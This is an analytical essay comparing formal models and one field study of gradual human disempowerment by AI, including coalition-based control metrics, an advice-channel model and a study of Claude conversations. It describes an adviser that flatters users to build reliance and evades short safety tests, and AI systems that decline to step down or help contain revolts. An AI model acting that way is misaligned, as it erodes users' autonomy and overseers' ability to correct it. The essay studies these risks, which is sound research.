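Agenda control is hard to measure by counting coalitions because the result depends on where the analyst thinks the decision begins. Kenneth Arrow's framework, which is standard in social choice theory, takes the people and the options as fixed before the voting starts. If an AI system chooses the options for the five-member committee, the vote itself still has ten minimal coalitions, and 100 percent of them are all-human. To capture the system's influence, the analyst has to include the earlier step of choosing the options. An option then passes only if the AI system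 lists it and three people vote for it, so all ten minimal coalitions include the AI system and the all-human share is zero.

### What a count of coalitions leaves out

The metrics measure who can decide, not whether the decisions are good. Suppose two members of a five-person committee take bribes, and AI systems that vote honestly replace them. Nine of the ten all-human coalitions disappear, but the committee's decisions may improve. A committee of five people could also neglect everything at a school except test scores, and its share of all-human coalitions would stay at 100 percent. The model can therefore show a loss of human control, but not harm to any other value.

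The metrics also treat members as separate even if they always act together. Suppose the committee's two AI members run on the same model and always vote the same way, while each of the three people votes yes or no at random. The people split two to one in 75 percent of votes, and in those votes the AI pair decides the result. Each person's vote changes the result only 25 percent of the time.

A person can also hold a vote without using it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. One such rule might require every decisive coalition to include a person. The committee would meet this requirement with two AI members but not with three. But an organization could also meet it by appointing people who approve whatever the AI system recommends. Human presence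 would then be a proxy for human control, subject to Goodhart's law.

Boudreaux suggests other signs to watch, including how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. These would help to show when people are approving recommendations without checking them, though a low override rate could also mean that the recommendations have improved.

Finally, the metrics measure control over a given set of decisions, but AI can also give people new things to decide. A person's share of control over each decision can fall while the range of things they can do grows. Boudreaux mentions being able to build apps and simulations that once seemed out of reach, and feels that AI has in many ways increased a single user's control.

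### Is the end state irreversible?

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition consists of one AI system, that system is a dictator in the social choice sense.

This description also fits groups that nobody would worry about, though. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous has only one minimal decisive coalition, all twelve jurors. Five AI systems that vote by majority have ten minimal coalitions, just as five people do. People can therefore lose all control over a committee without the committee getting any closer to having a single minimal coalition. Distance from the end state is a useful warning only when combined with a record of who is in the coalitions.

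Moon and Boudreaux also treat the end state as irreversible. Counting coalitions can't show that, because the count describes a decision rule at one moment, and whether people can change the rule depends on who controls changes to it. Suppose a company hands every board decision to one AI system, but its shareholders can dismiss the system at their annual meeting. The board has reached the end state, yet people can reverse it within a year. But if the committee in the earlier example appoints its own members, three AI members are enough to keep people out for good, even though the committee still has ten minimal coalitions.

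If "all choices" includes the choice of who decides, an AI system in the end state could lawfully refuse to step down. But the state would be permanent only if people kept following the rules, and people have overthrown many rulers who held every formal power.

In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons to expect the loss to last. AI systems might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be complicated and expensive. All three are plausible empirical claims, but the mathematics of coalitions doesn't imply any of them. The evidence on lost skill is mixed. The report treats whether the loss would last as partly open, since it recommends that organizations assess whether they could still restore human decision-making. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would estimate how a new AI model might affect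 human decision-making.

### An adviser that can only talk

An AI system can also gain control without a vote or an agenda, if people get used to following its advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and an AI adviser that can do nothing except send messages. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This *influence coefficient* changes over time:

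next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, someone who starts by ignoring the adviser follows it 10 percent of the time after one such message and 19 percent after two.

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. For example, suppose a person can do a hard task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0, and always does the hard one when alone. If ε is 0.3 and the adviser keeps recommending the easy task, the person gets 0.7 per round on average. Oberman proves that this guarantee never rises as ε rises, whatever the person's goals.

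The other main result concerns when an adviser would build reliance on purpose. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and the model assumes that the more people rely on an adviser, the more they approve of the same answer. Flattery and other messages that build reliance are slightly less useful, so they reduce approval now but increase it later.

In Oberman's example, sending one such message loses the adviser 0.1 of approval but raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The adviser's *discount factor* is 0.95, meaning that approval in the next round counts 95 percent as much as approval now. In a 16-round session, the discounted gain over the 15 later rounds is 0.102, which exceeds the 0.1 lost, so the best strategy is to send the message. In a 15-round session, the gain is only 0.097, so the best strategy is to answer helpfully every time.

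The numbers are illustrative, so the 16-round threshold is not an estimate for real systems. In the model, the same system with the same reward can be safe in short sessions and unsafe in long ones. A safety test that used only short conversations would miss the change.

When there is no session limit and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser builds reliance if its discount factor is above about 0.91, then stops once further gains are too small to cover the cost. With the same numbers, a person who starts at ε = 0 ends up as follows:

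| Adviser's discount factor | Rounds spent building reliance | Final share of advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 459 | 99% |

### Safeguards and assumptions

Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. A test before release showing that people mostly ignore the adviser doesn't help, because the adviser's later messages change how much they listen. Checking how far each message could shift behavior doesn't help either, because no message can shift it by more than the current ε, and so every message passes a test that allows a shift of that size.

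An outside cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, but the general limit Oberman proves is loose. At a discount factor of 0.95, it rules nothing out unless the cap is below 5 percent. Resetting the adviser's influence after short sessions can remove the incentive to build reliance, but it also loses useful memory and continuity. Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened. Oberman also points out that the people who set a cap may use AI themselves, so the cap may not stay independent of AI influence.

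The model's most restrictive assumption is that a person either follows the advice or acts as if they had never heard it. In Oberman's example, a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. The model leaves out such inferences, which are much of what makes advice useful. A person who can reason from the messages can guarantee at least as much as one who can't. Oberman leaves open whether that person's guarantee also falls steadily as ε rises.

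The result about the guarantee also requires that the adviser be able to recommend anything the person might do, which is realistic for a chatbot. Without this assumption, more reliance can leave an adviser less able to achieve its objective. For example, if it can only recommend the easy task but earns approval when the person does the hard one, it does better when the person ignores it. The model also keeps the person's goals and unaided skill fixed, so it does not cover loss of skill or persuasion that changes what people want.

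The guarantee is based on the worst the adviser could do, so it falls as ε rises even if the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. Such an adviser does the person no harm, and Oberman's overall index of disempowerment, which takes the adviser's actual behavior into account, is zero in this case. The model therefore distinguishes lost control from lost value, which a count of coalitions does not.

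Which measure matters more is partly a philosophical question. Oberman cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. On this view, a falling guarantee is a loss even if no one interferes, while someone who cares only about results would look at the index.

### A week of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team considers a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

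A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to these results. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
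|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software development.

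The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message drafted by Claude and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent, but none for value judgments. These figures are probably underestimates, because people may not notice the harm or may never return to mention it.

The rates of severe cases are less certain than the large sample suggests. More than 95 percent of the AI ratings were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Severe cases are also so rare that if the AI wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the reported cases. In a related category, the system was supposed to flag users who treated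 the AI as their master, but it also flagged some who made the AI call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people were affected. If severe distortions of beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 54 percent chance of at least one that year. If a few users accounted for most of them, nearly everyone else would have none. The study can't distinguish these cases because it didn't link conversations by the same person.

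### Do the conversations fit the models?

The field study by Sharma and colleagues measures something different from either model. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Oberman's first example of lost power is a driver who has followed an assistant's directions for a year and can't reconstruct the route alone. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, that driver would not be disempowered if the directions led where the driver wanted to go.

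Users' ratings give some support to Oberman's assumption about approval. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who had apparently acted on false beliefs also gave higher ratings than average, but those who showed signs of distorted actions or value judgments gave lower ones. An AI system trained directly on these ratings could learn to encourage some kinds of disempowerment.

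But companies don't usually train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that had learned to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. When they chose the answer it scored highest out of up to 32, the share of disempowering answers did not change much.

The conversations also suggest a different cause from the one in Oberman's model, where the adviser builds reliance to earn approval later. Users usually asked Claude to judge a partner or write a message for them, then accepted the result. Anthropic describes this as people giving up control voluntarily while Claude goes along with it. An adviser could produce the same pattern without planning to.

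Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People might have been deferring to Claude more, but it could also be that different users were giving ratings or that users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that reliance grows in the way Oberman's equation describes. Showing that would require following the same people for months and measuring how often they act on the advice.

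## What the models assume and whether they can be tested

Each model relies heavily on one or two assumptions. For each model, the table lists the assumption whose removal would most change the conclusion.

| Model | What someone optimizes | What declines | Key assumption | Is the loss bounded? | Does time appear? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | A proxy for some attributes | The other attributes, and eventually true utility | All attributes compete for the same resource | Only if attributes have lower bounds | Yes, but with no fixed speed | None |
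| Cross and colleagues | A proxy that passes a check | True utility | Unlimited optimizing power | Yes | No | None |
| Wang and Huang | An evaluation, mixed with people's goals | Effort on unmeasured attributes | Total effort is fixed | Yes | No | None |
| Karwowski and colleagues | A proxy reward | True reward, in about a fifth of runs | Randomly drawn rewards resemble real ones | Yes | No, only optimization pressure | Small simulated worlds |
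| Gao and colleagues | A reward model's score | A larger reward model's score | The larger model can stand in for people | Not in the fitted formulas | No, only the amount of optimization | Trained language models |
| Smaldino and McElreath | Nothing on purpose, but output decides who gets copied | Reliability of findings | Careless work is faster | Yes | Yes, in steps | Reviews of statistical power |
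| Braganza | A score in a contest | Work that serves the goal | Newcomers copy the winners | Yes | Yes, in rounds | Findings from contest experiments |
| Park and colleagues | Nothing, but people delegate more to better AI | Human skill | People learn only from work they do themselves | Yes | Yes, in steps of no fixed length | One observation per field, and school scores |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Nothing | Human control of decisions | Formal votes reflect real control | Yes | No | None |
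| Oberman | A user's approval | The result a person can guarantee | Reliance grows with use | Yes | Yes, in rounds | None |

Unlimited losses appear in these models only when attributes have no lower bound, or when someone extends Gao and colleagues' formulas far beyond their data. A bounded loss can still be total, for example when skill falls to zero. None of the models predicts when losses would occur.

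Where a model has data, the data rarely test its key assumption. The reviews of statistical power, for example, don't show that careless laboratories get copied more often.

### No single model covers the whole story

None of these models combines proxy optimization, competition and delegation, and possibly no published model does. The Oberman model comes close, because the adviser optimizes approval while the user's reliance grows, but the adviser has no rivals. If the user's skill also faded in that model, neither a cap on influence nor regular resets would limit the resulting loss. The Braganza model combines a proxy with competition but has no delegation.

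The evolutionary models of the collective-risk game combine competition with delegation, and their results are fairly encouraging. In a version Han and colleagues describe, where players could choose whether to delegate, picking a ready-made agent was the most beneficial choice in the long run. Adding more of these mechanisms to a model therefore doesn't necessarily make the outcome worse.

But the problems could also compound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of steady improvement holds only if the robot can't change the world much between corrections. Suppose that each year competition makes the robot 10 percent faster and fading skill makes people take 5 percent longer to correct it. The amount of change between corrections then doubles in about five years, compared with about seven years from competition alone and 14 from fading skill alone. These rates are invented, and a real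 joint model would have to include what determines them and whether people would respond by checking more often.

### Is the claim still vague?

The models define proxies, harm, reliance and control precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a given case meets the definition. This largely resolves the complaint that nobody has said what the claim means. The models do less to address Jedlička's complaint that the scenarios leave out institutions and conflict, because most of the models also leave these out.

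The definitions also differ on what counts as a loss. For example, Wang and Huang compare the outcome with the ideal, so they can report a loss even when people are better off than at the start. The claim that AI will erode what people value is therefore unclear unless it comes with a stated comparison.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, defines permanent disempowerment as surviving people losing their influence over society's direction and permanently losing every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence and temporary delegation don't meet this definition. The collapse in Park and colleagues' model wouldn't meet it either if people could still withdraw the AI and relearn the skill.

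This definition of permanent disempowerment is clear, but nobody could confirm that a society had met it, because that would require knowing that every later attempt at recovery would fail. A single successful recovery would show that the society hadn't met it.

### What data can refute

Data can show that a valid theorem doesn't apply to a particular case, but not that the theorem is false. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, unmeasured attributes end up at their lower bounds. Suppose a video site seems to have spent ten years maximizing its advertising revenue, yet its videos are still highly varied. The site must not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Variety may attract viewers, in which case it doesn't compete with revenue. The managers may not be maximizing revenue, or the site may not have finished optimizing.

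The last explanation is a problem because a defender could always use it, after ten years and again after fifty. Claims about what happens in the limit have the same weakness. For example, the claim that "true utility will eventually fall below its starting level" is consistent with a century of steady improvement. The results of Cross and colleagues also concern a limit, so they are consistent with good behavior in any actual system.

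A model can be tested only if it predicts when harm will occur, how much optimization will cause it, or what the next small step will do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sensitivities give the third kind of prediction. If a little more variety on a video site would now do people more good than the revenue lost by providing it, pushing revenue further should immediately make things worse. The site could test this by showing slightly more varied videos to a random group of users and comparing the lost revenue with the benefit to those users.

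Such a test needs some way to measure the benefit, even though the theory is about things nobody measures. This is possible because researchers can measure many attributes once, in a careful study of a few thousand people, even when measuring them every day would be too expensive. The tests can't cover attributes that nobody has thought of.

Researchers can also use a model to predict behavior under a different reward. Wang and Huang suggest estimating the alignment gap by comparing a system's behavior with and without evaluation. In the earlier example with two equally valuable tasks and square-root outputs, an 80/20 split of effort implies a gap of 0.5. If the gap stays the same, doubling the evaluation's weight on the measured task should change the split to 90/10. A split that stayed at 80/20 would be evidence against the model.

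### A model that comes with a test plan

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, explain in more detail than most how to test their model. Their model resembles Park and colleagues' and has the same two outcomes, full skill and full dependence. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each.

To locate the boundary, researchers would give people several batches of similar tasks, grade the results and record how often each person used AI. They would also include randomly chosen tasks without AI, because people might otherwise keep only the easy ones for themselves. The model then makes three predictions:

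- People on one side of the boundary should lose skill and delegate more, while those on the other side should do the opposite.
- Near the boundary, a small early change, such as some required practice, should change the final outcome for some people.
- Better AI should move the boundary so that the same person is more likely to lose the skill.

Huang and Vishnoi accept that their mechanism would be in doubt if someone's position relative to the boundary didn't predict how well they later work unaided. They illustrate the method with invented data on one learner, whose delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent over four batches while skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. In the fitted model, this learner is on the losing side of the boundary from the start. The example shows that researchers could do the calculation, but it isn't evidence that real people behave this way.

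An even more distinctive test would compare people who choose how much to delegate with people who have no choice. In the model, if forgetting is strong (a setting of 2) and an employer fixes the AI's share of the work at 20 percent, everyone ends up with a skill of 0.67, regardless of their starting skill. If people choose the share themselves, small differences can grow until some have all the skill and others have none. A randomized trial could check whether skill gaps close when the share is fixed and widen when people choose it.

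Huang and Vishnoi also consider a version of the model in which people learn from the AI's work, so heavy users keep some skill. Researchers would have to choose a version before collecting the data, because otherwise someone who disliked the trial's result could switch to this one afterwards.

Every model in the comparison could face some test of this sort:

| Model | What to measure | A result that would count against applying it |
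|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | The proxy, after people cut an unmeasured attribute | The proxy falls |
| Cross and colleagues | The true value of the outcomes a proxy ranks highest | Ever stronger searches keep finding good outcomes |
| Wang and Huang | How a system divides its effort | Changing the evaluation doesn't change the division |
| Karwowski and colleagues | The angle between a real proxy and a careful measure of the goal | Proxies with wide angles do no more harm than others |
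| Gao and colleagues | The larger model's score after much more optimization | The score doesn't follow the fitted curve |
| Smaldino and McElreath | The quality of methods in different scientific fields | Methods improve most where competition to publish is fiercest |
| Braganza | How far working practices drift towards a proxy | People who care about the goal drift as far as those who don't |
| Park and colleagues | Unaided skill as AI improves | Skill declines smoothly, with no sudden drop |
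| Huang and Vishnoi | Unaided skill among people who choose how much to delegate | Many people settle at half-time AI use and keep a steady level of skill |
| Moon and Boudreaux | The share of decisive coalitions that are all human | People still routinely overrule AI systems after the share reaches zero |
| Oberman | How often people follow advice over many months | Long-term users follow no more advice than new ones |

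Observations could count against most parts of the claim that optimizing a proxy degrades unmeasured values, though the complaint that none could is closer to the truth for the claim as a whole. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-*n* sampling has already passed a test it could have failed, but it could keep passing such tests without providing any evidence about whether societies lose control of their proxies.

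### When equations only restate a story

Putting a story into equations doesn't by itself test it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which governments rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. AI-driven media draw attention to dramatic crises, so governments neglect prevention. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, and officials hand more decisions to AI. Eventually people lose the ability to challenge those decisions.

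The main equation is

next C = C × (1 − δD − α)

where C is people's capacity to make and challenge decisions, and D is the share of decisions that AGI makes. The rate δ, set at 8 percent a year, represents the damage from delegation. The rate α, set at 9 percent, represents the damage from disuse and applies only when people aren't using their capacity.

Both rates can only reduce capacity, so it can stay the same or fall but cannot rise under any settings. Sahoo concludes that the loss is irreversible, but the equation already assumes this. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, which the equation doesn't allow.

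The "irreversibility threshold" has a similar problem. Sahoo reports that institutions would cross it after 15 to 20 years, but the equation does not change at that point. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 percent every year. It reaches half its original level after about four years and 5 percent after about 16, so the date of the crossing depends on which level the modeller chooses as the threshold.

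Sahoo tests the result with slower and faster rates of loss. The crossing always happens, after 8 to 50 years, and Sahoo takes this as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But any positive rates would give the same endpoint if delegation continued. A test that let people rebuild capacity would be more informative. If training restored 5 percent of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 23 percent even under full delegation, and would rise again once people took decisions back.

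Sahoo's reason for expecting people not to rebuild is that training would have to compete with crises and AI systems for money. This is a sensible hypothesis, but to test it, the model would have to include a budget and allow rebuilding to be either funded or not.

The data don't help much either. One of the studies Sahoo uses to set δ found that people's ability to correct AI fell by 10 to 15 percent a month. Sahoo treats this as roughly 10 to 15 percent a year, but a monthly decline of that size would compound to a loss of 72 to 86 percent over a year.

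Sahoo's main historical evidence is US federal spending on prevention, which reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. No government was delegating decisions to AGI in those years, so the figures can test only the part of the model about disuse. At Sahoo's rate of 9 percent a year, capacity left unused for 17 years would fall by 80 percent, whereas this spending fell by 39 percent. Spending isn't the same as capacity, and ordinary budget politics could explain the decline.

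Sahoo gives the same sums as 86 and 52 percent of all federal spending, which can't be right. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was around 5 percent. Sahoo may have meant shares of prevention and emergency spending combined.

A model is more useful if plausible settings can produce results that contradict the expected outcome. In Braganza's model, competitors could have drifted all the way to the proxy, but they stopped partway when they cared about the goal. The corrected version of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation produced a wave of careless replication that nobody had programmed in. Sahoo's capacity equation can't produce this kind of unexpected result.

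Sahoo suggests some useful measures, including how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs. The number of challenges is hard to interpret because Sahoo counts a fall as a sign of lost capacity, but also warns that a busy appeals process can make people comfortable with delegating more. The success rate of challenges would be more informative. If people often challenged AI decisions and frequently won, that would count against Sahoo's account.

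### Is this an ordinary social problem?

John and colleagues argue that proxy failure in governments, markets, biological evolution and AI is a single phenomenon. The theorems support them, because the proofs don't require the optimizer to be a machine. The critics are right that the mechanism is old, since the optimizer could be a school that maximizes test scores, a ministry that maximizes GDP or a university that maximizes publications.

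People who worry about proxy optimization in AI can't observe a superintelligence yet, but they can draw on decades of evidence about exams and publication counts. Even if the mechanism is familiar, its effects may not stay the same size, because AI could bring stronger optimization, wider scale or weaker correction.

A school that cares too much about exams usually stops well short of the highest possible scores, because teachers get tired and most of them like their pupils. In the recommender example, stopping at 99 percent of the proxy's maximum would have avoided any net harm, so a more thorough optimizer could do much more harm. But in experiments on language models, larger models didn't always do worse when optimized against a flawed proxy.

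Most of the models have only one optimizer, so they can't represent the difference between many separate choices and one shared choice. Suppose a hundred schools each choose their own teaching software, and each has a 10 percent chance of picking a product that leaves children lonely. About ten schools will have the problem, and parents can see that children at the other schools are happier. If every school uses the same product, there is a 10 percent chance that all hundred have the problem. The expected number of affected schools is ten either way, but if the shared product is harmful, no unaffected school is left for comparison.

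People have usually been able to recognize a bad measure without relying on the measure itself. A parent can notice an unhappy child without looking at the school's exam results. Delegation could remove some of these checks if AI systems also assess the children, summarize the parents' complaints and advise the inspectors. This may be the biggest difference between AI and earlier proxies, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. Studies of lost skill disagree, and they provide little evidence about whether a whole society would stop noticing bad measures.

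### Would people let it happen?

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička presents the most developed case against a smooth decline. The central argument is that people interpret what is happening to them and act on it. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could instead prevent that loss. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, perhaps long before such AI arrives.

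Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, while the Chinese state tightly controls both AI companies and public debate. Within each country, people whose jobs depend on AI could come into conflict with people who have lost work to it. Many of those losing work are skilled professionals, who may organize more easily than the textile workers of 1811 did.

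Defenders of the slow story can reply that several of the formal models already contain forces that limit the damage. The competitors in Braganza's model care about the goal, and the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can replace the proxy. The critique is a more serious problem for the informal scenarios and for models like Sahoo's.

They can also reply that resistance doesn't necessarily correct the problem. People protest about harms they can see, such as lost jobs. A government could respond by protecting employment figures while less visible values continue to decline, so the protest would replace one proxy with another.

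The most important reply is that losing influence may itself make people less able to resist. American screenwriters had some power when they went on strike in 2023 because studios needed scripts, but a strike by workers nobody needs would cost their employer nothing. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI-assisted security forces could contain a revolt.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each year AI systems destroy either 4 or 6 points of value out of 100, and resistance restores a fifth of the accumulated loss. In the last column, resistance also weakens in proportion to the loss, so it has half its original strength when half the value is gone.

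| Points destroyed each year | Resistance keeps its strength | Resistance weakens as losses grow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Loss stops at 20 points | Loss stops at about 28 points |
| 6 | Loss stops at 30 points | Loss continues until nothing is left |

If resistance keeps its strength, Jedlička is right that the decline stops, though people don't recover everything they lost. If resistance weakens, it can never restore more than 5 points a year, so a modest increase in the damage turns a limited loss into a total one. Neither side has measured how AI affects people's power to resist. Strike outcomes and successful appeals against automated decisions would be reasonable things to measure first.

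Jedlička concedes that societies have often corrected their mistakes, but warns that this may be survivorship bias and that a more intelligent AI could be harder to correct. Jedlička adds that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that the slow scenarios could unfold more or less as described for a long time before a sudden revolution interrupted them.

This last concession exposes Jedlička to the charge critics make against the slow story, that it can't be tested. If a revolt can come at any time, without warning, twenty quiet years wouldn't count against the critique. Jedlička acknowledges that the critique isn't a complete predictive model and leaves the question of when each social mechanism becomes decisive to future research.

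Comparing countries could test both the models of delegation and Jedlička's view that societies can choose a different path. Suppose some countries restrict AI in schools and others don't, and researchers regularly test what pupils can do without it. If unaided skill fell only where AI was unrestricted, that would support both. If it fell just as far everywhere, researchers would have to find out whether the restrictions had failed or something other than AI had caused the decline.
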